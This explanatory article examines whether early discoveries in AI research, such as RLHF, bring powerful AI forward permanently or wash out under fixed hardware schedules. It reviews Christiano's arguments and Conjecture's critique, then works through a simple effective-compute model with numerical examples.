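# Why head starts in AI research may wash out under fixed compute and hardware schedules

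## What sets the pace of AI progress

A head start in AI research is how much earlier someone finds an idea than others would have. It washes out if, after some date, AI systems are as capable as they would have been without it. Some researchers argue that most head starts wash out because the supply of chips, data centers and money sets the pace of progress, and because another group would soon have had the same idea.

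Whether a head start in AI research lasts matters most to people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of their methods also make models more capable. The dispute began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. If a method like this brings powerful AI forward by a year, the world has a year less to prepare, and a safety researcher might reasonably leave the work undone or unpublished. If the head start disappears, the same work does little harm. The answer depends on how companies build AI models and which inputs they can get more of at short notice.

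### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Building one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on specialized chips in data centers. "Compute" is the general word for this arithmetic, whether it goes to training a model, running it for users or testing ideas. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* works through the case of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running for two months at 30% of their top speed. They perform around 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of the training run behind DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

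Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer splits a very large body of text and code into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the model predicts each next token well. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average score over all the tokens of a text, and a lower loss is better. In later sections, "pretraining loss" means this average on text the model has not seen before.

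A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions or work through hard problems. Post-training improves both abilities, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes taking a base model through both steps separately for mathematics, coding and other fields, then training a single model to imitate the resulting specialists.

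When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Post-training now takes a significant share too, but it still builds on what pretraining supplies. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models on records of human games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. For one of the smallest models, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The chess models were tiny by frontier standards, but a language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

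Pretraining and post-training need not improve at the same time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. OpenAI's gains in those years therefore came almost entirely from post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement.

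Before the final training run, developers try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, generate artificial training data, and train some models that they never release. This work takes most of their spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training of released models took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These figures are shares of dollars spent. The experiments' share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

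### Which inputs can change in weeks, and which take years

Better models come from five inputs: compute, algorithms, data, researchers and money. A company can raise money in a single round of funding. Turning the money into compute takes longer, and the larger the sum, the longer the wait. Epoch AI gives these rough lead times:

| What the money has to pay for | Size of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
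| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The leading companies buy at the lower end of this table. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The giant data centers covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity.

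The amount of new AI computing capacity that comes into use each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the chips that come into use this quarter depend on orders placed and construction begun some time ago. The hardware schedule is the set of dates on which new chips, data centers and power come into use. A discovery made today can do little to change the next few dates.

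Within weeks, a company can reallocate the chips it already has among experiments, final training runs and paying customers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it chose to focus on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Meanwhile, its total spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

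Once a team knows that a new algorithm works, it can write the code and use it in its next training run, without waiting for a factory to be built. Discovering the algorithm can't be scheduled, however, and testing it takes compute. The time needed to improve data varies. Engineers can refilter an existing collection of text fairly quickly, but a new set of expert-written problems takes people and time. Below, "algorithmic progress" includes better data as well as better methods, because both let a developer reach the same result with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what is called algorithmic progress may be better data.

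The supply of research labor used to grow slowly too, because universities had to train researchers and companies had to hire them. AI systems now do part of the work, so a company can add some research labor by running more copies of a model, and that supply now depends partly on chips. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

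### Scaling laws and effective compute

To compare a better method with a larger stock of chips, researchers need a common unit. They get one from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources that go into training and the quality of the model that comes out. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss of a language model falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the recipe: as compute grows, model and dataset should grow at an equal pace. For compute alone, the simplest form of the law is

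L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. (Many versions add a further constant for the part of any text that no model could predict.) In words, each time compute doubles, the loss falls by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, each doubling would lower the loss by about 3.4%, and cutting the loss in half would take 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. This is why developers spend so heavily on chips, and also why they value any method that gets the same loss for less.

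The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a common measure for improvements as different as better prompts and the use of a web browser. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain.

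Example – A method that halves the compute needed

A company has 100,000 chips and three months to train a model. Its researchers find a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2. This doubles the company's effective compute. It could train the model it had planned with 50,000 chips, or use all 100,000 to train a model that would have needed 200,000 under the old method.

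A better training method can be equivalent to a second set of chips for training, but not necessarily for other uses. For example, the chips could also be used to serve more customers, which the method may not help with.

Researchers can estimate the gain from a new method by working out how much more compute the older method would have needed to match it. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, beat the earlier GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on some of those tests. The estimate can vary a good deal with the test. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup Magic fits a scaling law to its own training recipe and compares the curve with the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro.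 For the same two recipes, it finds a gain of 45 times on unseen research papers and 127 times on worked mathematics problems.

The gain can also vary with the amount of compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to get the same result as the old method does with compute C. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design saves about a tenth of the compute in a small training run and three quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. A single multiplier is good enough for the examples in this section.

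Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the cost of the small model. But Epoch AI notes that it does not by itself let a developer go beyond what the larger model could already do. A large measured gain from distillation may therefore help followers catch up without advancing the frontier.

### Three claims about a head start

Suppose a research group finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 in January 2027, and someone else would otherwise have found it in January 2028, so the head start is twelve months. Suppose also that every developer adopts the method immediately, and that the compute available for training doubles every nine months on a fixed hardware schedule.

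Throughout 2027, the early discovery gives developers twice the effective compute they would otherwise have had. A model that would otherwise have needed the chips of October 2027 is possible in January. From January 2028 onward, developers would have had the same method and the same chips anyway, so the head start no longer makes a difference, and a capability due in 2030 still arrives in 2030.

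People who say that a head start "doesn't matter" may have any of these claims in mind:

- The date does not move. Powerful AI arrives when it would have arrived anyway, like the capability due in 2030.
- The date moves by less than the head start. The model due in October 2027 arrives nine months early, although the idea behind it came twelve months early. With a smaller gain, or faster growth in compute, the shift would be smaller still.
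- Only the order of discoveries changes. Powerful AI arrives on the same date, but one idea now comes before another instead of after it. Developers might learn to train models on human ratings before they learn to build very large ones, for instance. The models that people use and study in the meantime are then different, even though the date at the end is not.

A safety researcher would draw a different conclusion in each case. If the work does not move the date, no time is lost. If it moves the date by less than the head start, the researcher has to weigh the lost time against the good the work does. If it changes only the order, the researcher only has to consider whether the new order is safer.

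A head start that eventually washes out can still make some models arrive earlier. In the example, the head start washes out in January 2028, but the model due in October 2027 still arrives nine months early. If that model were the powerful AI that people worry about, it would not reassure them that the head start washed out later.

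## The argument that a head start washes out, and its critics

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step toward training AI systems to do what people want, even on tasks that people find hard to judge. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, and some safety researchers came to think the work had done more harm than good because it made AI more useful and profitable. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

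### Christiano's defense of his RLHF research

Christiano expected other people to develop RLHF if he did not. As models improve, companies gain more from training them on human ratings, so somebody is more likely to try it. Instead of RLHF, companies could also train a model to imitate good answers, which he thought worked nearly as well, or patch obvious faults in cruder ways. In the discussion below the essay, he said that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway.

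He also thought that safety researchers contribute little to the speed of AI progress, because there are few of them, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many people are working on a problem. In a footnote, he made a "wild" guess that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, which agrees with his guess that he brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

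Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating what AI models could do. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. Slower growth in spending has a similar effect, because a company that spends little today has more room to increase its spending later. Christiano would rather the first models that can transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of holding RLHF back.

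### The half-year estimate

The following month, the AI safety company Conjecture published a criticism, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). In the discussion below the post, Christiano considered a discovery that makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked a year from now. He found it very plausible that this would bring overall timelines forward by half a year. Before powerful AI arrives, investors also have to commit more money, chips have to improve, people have to learn the field, and companies have to build products. An impressive model speeds up all of these, but each takes time of its own, so none of them moves forward by the full year.

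Later in 2023, he applied the estimate to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). If companies spend billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents go unmade, and someone will make them quickly once the money arrives. Making one of those improvements now leaves less to do later. He guessed that each day gained this way slows later progress by half a day, and was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day. A one-year gain would bring powerful AI forward by a full year at 0 and by about five weeks at 0.9.

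Christiano used hardware as an example. If AI companies bought every available GPU (the main type of AI chip) today, they could train bigger models next year. To train even bigger models after that, they would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and then for it to build new factories.

However, the world can't get time back on every kind of progress. If chips, algorithms and everything else were all one day ahead, powerful AI would arrive one day earlier, so the average amount given back across all kinds of progress is zero. Christiano thought the amount was above zero for software and well below zero for compute, meaning that he expected a day gained through better or more plentiful chips to bring powerful AI forward by more than a day. His argument therefore offers some reassurance about finding algorithms early, but not about building chip factories early.

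### Why obvious ideas should wash out fastest

Christiano singled out chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and RLHF. He argued that if AI progress is slow only because nobody has thought of one of these ideas, the delay won't last, because both are fairly obvious and neither takes long to develop. Researchers who come to the idea late may even skip the first version and start with a better one. A shortage of chip factories, by contrast, lasts for years after everyone has noticed it.

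Conjecture used chain-of-thought prompting as a counterexample. It said that a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Companies then trained models to use it, and the models improved significantly. Christiano replied that people inside the AI companies had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. According to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, people found it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model.

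In both accounts, some people found the idea early and most of the field took it up later. The accounts differ on whether most researchers were waiting for better models or hadn't heard of the idea. Earlier publicity would have changed little in the first case but would have mattered in the second. The repeated discoveries favor Christiano's explanation, but he also noted that few people had access to GPT-3 at the time, which would have slowed the spread of any trick, however obvious.

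### The argument in numbered premises

Christiano did not set his argument out step by step. Put together from the two essays and his comments, it runs as follows:

1. (Replacement) If one researcher does not find an idea, another will find it, or will find a substitute that works nearly as well.
2. (Replacement) The other researcher will do so quickly once the idea becomes valuable, provided that it is fairly obvious and has no long lead time.
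3. (Neither) Safety researchers account for a small part of AI progress, so any head start they create is short.
4. (Hardware) Chips, data centers and chip factories take a long time to build, and better AI today brings them forward by less than the head start.
5. (Neither) The same is true of funding, trained people and finished products.
6. (Both) An easy gain that someone takes now is not there to take later. Researchers can't discover the same idea twice, and companies can't buy the same chips twice.

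Therefore, an early discovery brings powerful AI forward by less than the head start, and perhaps by very little.

The hardware premise alone is not enough to show that a head start washes out. If nobody else would ever have found a method, developers would keep its benefit permanently, even on a fixed hardware schedule.

Even if other researchers would have found the method later, the head start may not wash out, because they can use the time saved to find the next method early. Christiano gave a version of this argument as a reason for developing RLHF when he did, since it let safety researchers start on the next thing sooner. Researchers working on AI capabilities can do the same, unless something such as a chip shortage holds them up.

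### Does a small gain grow over time?

Conjecture argued that progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, and that even a small push early on has large effects later. Its post includes a hypothetical graph in which a slight early increase makes the first "lethal" AI arrive much sooner.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that the increase in the graph is not slight at all. It moves the field ahead by a third to a half of the time that was left before the catastrophe. To have an effect that large, he thought, someone would need a discovery on the scale of getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's compute. He also objected to the mathematics. If capability C grows in proportion to its current level, then

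dC/dt = k × C, which gives C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt)

where t is time, C₀ is the starting level and k is the growth rate. Now suppose that a discovery multiplies capability by m. Since m × e^(kt) is the same as e^(k(t + ln(m)/k)), capability is now where it would otherwise have been after a further ln(m)/k of time. This amount does not depend on t, so every later milestone arrives early by the same interval.

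Example – A 10% jump when capability doubles every year

| Years after the discovery | Capability without it | Capability with it | Gap in capability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 50 days |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,520 | 320 | 50 days |
| 10 | 102,400 | 112,640 | 10,240 | 50 days |

Conjecture is right that the gap in capability grows. But a safety researcher mainly needs to know when dangerous AI will arrive, and that date moves by 50 days whether it is one year or ten years away.

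Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people of compounding. For example, if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more in ten years (about $12.4 billion). Shah asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would have the same value if someone made it later. If all investment in AI grows by 20% a year, the extra money is the same share of the total in the tenth year as in the first. If the field spends $100 billion now, an extra $2 billion puts it about 40 days ahead, and it will still be about 40 days ahead in ten years.

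Another commenter suggested that the shift in dates might grow on a steeper curve, where the growth rate keeps rising. However, the same reasoning applies to any curve on which the speed of progress depends only on current capability. A discovery that moves the field to where it would have been in two months keeps it on the same path, two months ahead from then on. For the lead to grow, the discovery must also change something else, such as how much investors spend.

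So the commenters refute the claim that a small gain grows into a large one just because progress is exponential. This doesn't establish Christiano's conclusion, because a lead could stay the same size forever instead of washing out. To show that a year's lead shrinks to half a year, he needs the premises about hardware and other slow inputs. Conjecture could challenge those premises directly if impressive models bring forward enough investment to speed up construction, as some people believe ChatGPT did.

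There is a little evidence on whether fast progress now means slower progress later. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that researches trends in AI, described unpublished work on advances in AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterward, though the rate should have dropped if Christiano were right. The data set was small, and the group had not done rigorous statistics. The commenter still guessed that Christiano was right. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI supported his view fairly strongly, and wrote that he had not seen anyone lay out the opposing case, that momentum from early progress leads to more progress later.

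### Would someone else have found it?

Conjecture has a stronger argument against the first premise, that another researcher would have found the idea. Markets become efficient only when enough well-informed people compete in them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and companies felt little commercial pressure. Conjecture conceded that something as simple as RLHF might have come along eventually, but an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others.

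Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, had already raised a more specific doubt in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the staff were the same people. He also did not consider Schulman a good example of a replacement, because Schulman too had safety motives. He would have found it more convincing to see RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano had not influenced.

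Habryka also doubted the substitutes for RLHF. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka judged Sydney commercially unviable and took this as a sign that RLHF had mattered a great deal. Another participant blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not.

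These objections weaken the first premise for RLHF in the years before ChatGPT, but they do not show that RLHF would have stayed undiscovered. Christiano thought that if nobody had adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Still, the claim that someone else would have done it means little without a date. Christiano made a similar point about ChatGPT's effect on funding, asking how much money had arrived sooner because of it, and how much sooner.

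### Do small contributions add up?

Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher dismissed their own effect as small, the effects would quickly add up. This is an objection to the third premise, that safety researchers account for little of AI progress. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano offered a rough formula for the cost of speeding up AI as a share of the benefit of safety research:

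cost ÷ benefit = A × B × C

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up AI when they ignore this side effect, compared with how much they would speed it up if they were trying to. He put it at 10%.
- C is the harm from speeding up AI capabilities by a month, divided by the good from speeding up safety research by a month. He put it at 10.

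The result is 1% to 10%. His own estimate was nearer 1%, because he thought capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what is bringing powerful AI closer. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce.

The formula accounts for Conjecture's objection, because A already counts all safety researchers together. Its weak point is B, which Christiano acknowledged many safety researchers would put at 100%, or at 1,000% for work they consider good. If A is 10%, the harm would equal the benefit at the first value and be ten times as large at the second. Someone who believes that RLHF made ChatGPT a success would choose a high value of B for that project, whatever the average for the field.

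Christiano also complained that people credit single events with so much influence that the total comes to far more than 100%. This is a useful check, but the total can correctly exceed 100%. As one commenter pointed out, if two founders could not have started a company without each other, each deserves full credit for it. Christiano himself noted that independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred separate causes could each shift AI investment by $10 billion even if the total typically varies by only $100 billion.

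### Plausible arguments that excuse acceleration

Some of Conjecture's criticism concerns the people who make the argument. Work on AI capabilities brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find reasons to do it more easily than reasons not to. A single group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so more groups will do so than is ideal. Conjecture therefore wanted an overwhelming case, not just a plausible one, before anyone accelerates AI in the name of safety.

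Shah replied that the replacement argument implies only that accelerating AI does little harm, not that there is a reason to do it, and that nobody could reasonably use it to defend pure capabilities work. At the places where he had worked, he had not noticed the incentives that Conjecture described. Conjecture then explained that its main concern was deliberate acceleration rather than the side effects of safety research. The two sides are fairly close on this. Christiano said that accelerating AI is generally bad, and he strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way to make AI safer.

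In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo lists Christiano's position among ideas about AI that, in his view, rely too heavily on economics. He also writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the danger of a compute overhang to justify faster progress until it became more useful to push for more chip production. If so, the argument was convenient for Altman, which is a good reason to examine its premises closely but doesn't make any of them false.

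### When it is harmless to close a gap early

A commenter who had joined OpenAI set out what must hold before it is clearly good to close a gap between what AI can do and what people have got it to do. It must be extremely likely that someone will close the gap sooner or later. Closing it early must also have no effect on capabilities after the date when someone else would have closed it. This second condition fails if:

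- impressive demonstrations lead people to spend more money sooner
- researchers get new ideas from having longer to use the better systems
- the gap was the only thing standing between the world and powerful AI.

To illustrate the harmless case, the commenter imagined a button in a world where powerful AI is certain to arrive in ten years. Pressing it makes five years of research happen at once, then stops all research for five years. Work then resumes exactly where it would have been, with the same funding and ideas, so the arrival date does not change.

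The first condition is a stricter version of the replacement premise, and Conjecture's remarks on inefficient markets count against it. The second is stricter than the hardware premise because it allows no extra spending at all. The commenter at first concluded that anyone unsure of these conditions should leave the gap open, but later made the weaker claim that the benefit of closing a gap is usually much smaller than the harm from lost time. Christiano doesn't need either condition to hold perfectly, because he claims only that gaining a year now means losing less than a year later. If a demonstration leads to a little extra spending, the loss might be eight months instead of his half a year. If it leads to enough new spending to bring forward the next generation of data centers, the loss could exceed a year.

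## A simple model of when an early idea changes later dates

In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Shah asked Conjecture to write down equations for its view of AI progress and put numbers into them. Conjecture replied that this would be a poor use of its time because nobody understands progress in enough detail. Even a very simple model can show which assumptions make a head start disappear and which make it last, although it can't predict when powerful AI will arrive. The numbers here are only illustrative.

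### What an idea is worth in time

The model starts from effective compute:

E(t) = A(t) × C(t)

where t is time in years, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical compute. C follows a fixed hardware schedule and grows by a factor gC each year. Everyone's ordinary research raises A by a factor gA each year, so effective compute grows by gA × gC a year. An AI system reaches a given level of capability when E reaches a given level.

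Now a researcher finds idea X, which has a compute-equivalent gain of m, and all developers adopt it immediately. E jumps by a factor of m. Without X, the field would have needed d years of ordinary growth to get equally far:

(gA × gC)^d = m, which gives d = ln m / ln(gA × gC)

So d is the time the idea saves. Suppose compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. An idea that doubles efficiency then saves ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months. A 10% improvement saves two weeks, and a tenfold improvement saves 11 months. The same doubling saved nine months in the earlier example, where only compute grew, because an idea saves less time when effective compute grows faster.

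AI Impacts (2015) uses the same conversion for the history of technology, measuring a sudden jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. The jump in light intensity from argon flashes, a very bright artificial light, equaled about 1,000 years of progress.

The formula simplifies heavily by treating m, gA and gC as constants. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates gA at 3.5, with a wide margin of error, which is close to the 3 assumed here. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, so a growth rate from a few years ago may already be too low. The value of m can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains it measures to a few changes that save more compute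 in large training runs than in small ones. Effective compute is also a rough concept. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on it but notes that the concept neglects many important features of algorithmic progress.

### Case 1: someone else finds the idea later

Suppose others would have found X h years later. No date can move by more than the smaller of h and d, and dates after the rediscovery do not move. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the light bulb as an example of progress that plausibly washed out. If Edison had not invented it, someone else probably would have soon afterward.

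Example – A doubling that arrives one year early

Here m = 2, gC = 4, gA = 3 and h = 1 year. The table shows months since the early discovery, and effective compute relative to its level just before the discovery.

| Effective compute needed | Date without the head start | Date with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 months | at once | 3.3 months |
| 8 times | 10.0 months | 6.7 months | 3.3 months |
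| 12 times | 12.0 months | 8.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 18 times | 12.0 months | 10.6 months | 1.4 months |
| 24 times | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | none |
| 100 times | 18.9 months | 18.9 months | none |

The fourth row shows the head start running out. Without the head start, effective compute would have jumped from 12 to 24 times the starting level when others found X, so a model that needed 18 times the starting level would have become possible that day.

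A one-year head start therefore moves the first few dates by about a quarter of a year and does not change later ones. If others would have found X after one month, no date could move by more than a month, even though the idea is still worth 3.3 months.

Nobody knows h in advance. Suppose that each year X remains unknown, there is a 50% chance that someone finds it. The chance that it would still be unknown after five years is 1 in 32. On average, finding it today moves a date five years away by roughly 3.3 months ÷ 32, or about three days, and a date one year away by nearly two months. A safety researcher who expects powerful AI very soon therefore has more reason to worry about an obvious idea than one who expects it in ten years.

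### Case 2: nobody else would have found it

If nobody would ever have found X or a substitute, every later date moves earlier by d, even though the hardware schedule is the same as in the first case. Systems due in 2030 and 2040 both arrive 3.3 months early.

A lasting idea saves more time when compute grows more slowly. If compute stopped growing, gC would be 1 and d would be ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The field would have to make up the factor of 2 through better algorithms alone, which takes longer than when chips are also being added.

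Even 7.6 months may be too low, because developers use compute to find better algorithms. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithmic progress eventually slows in proportion to the growth of compute. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), algorithmic growth then falls from threefold to about 1.7-fold, and d doubles to 6.7 months. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would keep slowing and d would keep rising.

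There may be ideas that nobody else would have had. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord points out that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, but the phonetic alphabet only once. He calls a change that brings everything forward by the same amount, including bad events, an "advancement". For example, Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers a technology that inevitably leads to human extinction soon after its discovery, so that if all progress comes a year sooner, extinction does too.

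The lead can still fade without any rediscovery if an early gain makes later gains harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues take their equation for algorithmic progress from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

where R is experiment compute (the compute that developers spend on testing ideas) and k, β and λ are positive constants. Because β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more experiment compute than the last. A developer that jumps ahead therefore finds the next steps harder than it otherwise would have. If R keeps growing, A gradually returns to a path that depends on R and hardly at all on the jump. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months, because compute is growing so quickly.

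Example – A doubling that fades

If β and λ are both 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = k × R. If R grows fourfold each year, then without X, A would also grow fourfold a year from a starting level of 1. X raises the starting level to 2, but this extra 1 stays the same size while research adds more and more to A.

| Time since the discovery | A without X | A with X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
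| 6 months | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 16 | 17 | 1.06 |

This supports Christiano's premise that an easy gain taken now is not available later. It also gives hardware a larger role, although the lead erodes because compute grows, not because the schedule is fixed. Under the equation, the field would keep the time it had gained if experiment compute stopped growing. The lead also does not fade if X works alongside other improvements without making them harder to find.

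### Case 3: the idea takes another idea's place

Developers may have more ideas than they can test. Suppose they have enough experiment compute to establish only one new idea each year, and X, Y and Z each double algorithmic efficiency. By default, they would establish Y in 2027, X in 2028 and Z in 2029. If they test X first, they have to test Y later.

| By the end of | Original order | X first, from the same budget | X from outside the budget |
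|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Y | X | X and Y |
| 2028 | Y and X | X and Y | X, Y and Z |
| 2029 | Y, X and Z | X, Y and Z | X, Y, Z and a fourth idea |

In the two middle columns, efficiency doubles once a year whichever idea comes first. X arrives a year early, Y arrives a year late, and no capability date moves. The dates stay exactly the same only if X and Y improve efficiency by the same factor. If X tripled efficiency and Y doubled it, developers would be ahead by a factor of 1.5 until they found Y, and level again after that.

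The last column shows what happens if finding X uses none of the budget, perhaps because a university group finds it with its own chips or a mathematician works it out on paper. Developers still find Y in 2027, but they can then find Z in 2028, and from then on they are one idea ahead. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, as before, and algorithms improve twofold, effective compute grows eightfold a year and the extra doubling puts them four months ahead. The lead lasts until the ideas run out, so it would disappear in 2029 if there were no fourth idea.

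In the first case, the lead vanished completely because the people who would have found X a year later did nothing else with the time they saved. That assumption is reasonable if finding X would have taken them an afternoon, or if the next idea has to wait for larger models. If they would have spent a year running experiments to find X, they can now spend that year on something else, and part of the lead remains.

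Researchers disagree about whether experiment compute limits discovery this strictly. If the limit is only partial, testing X early would delay some of the work on Y, and dates would move by less than X is worth.

### Case 4: the idea raises investment or speeds up research

So far the model has assumed that X only makes AI systems more efficient, but X might also change how fast C or A grows. Suppose X impresses companies so much that from then on they run 50% more chips than they otherwise would have, which breaks the assumption of a fixed hardware schedule. By the date others would have found X, the original gain has disappeared, but the extra chips still put the field ln 1.5 / ln 12 = 0.16 years ahead, or about two months.

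An idea can also speed up research. A new tool for running experiments might let developers improve their algorithms fourfold each year instead of threefold, so effective compute grows 16-fold a year instead of 12-fold.

| A system otherwise due in | Time gained if nobody else finds the tool | Time gained if others find it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 5 years | 6.2 months | 1.2 months |
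| 10 years | about a year | 1.2 months |

In the middle column, the lead grows as long as the faster research continues. Ord calls this a "speed-up". He doubts that people can often cause one, because any possible speed-up would probably have happened anyway. In that case, finding it early is only an advancement, as in the right-hand column, but it still produces a lasting gain of 1.2 months. During the year in which only one group of developers had the tool, they used it to find other things, and those findings remain after the rediscovery.

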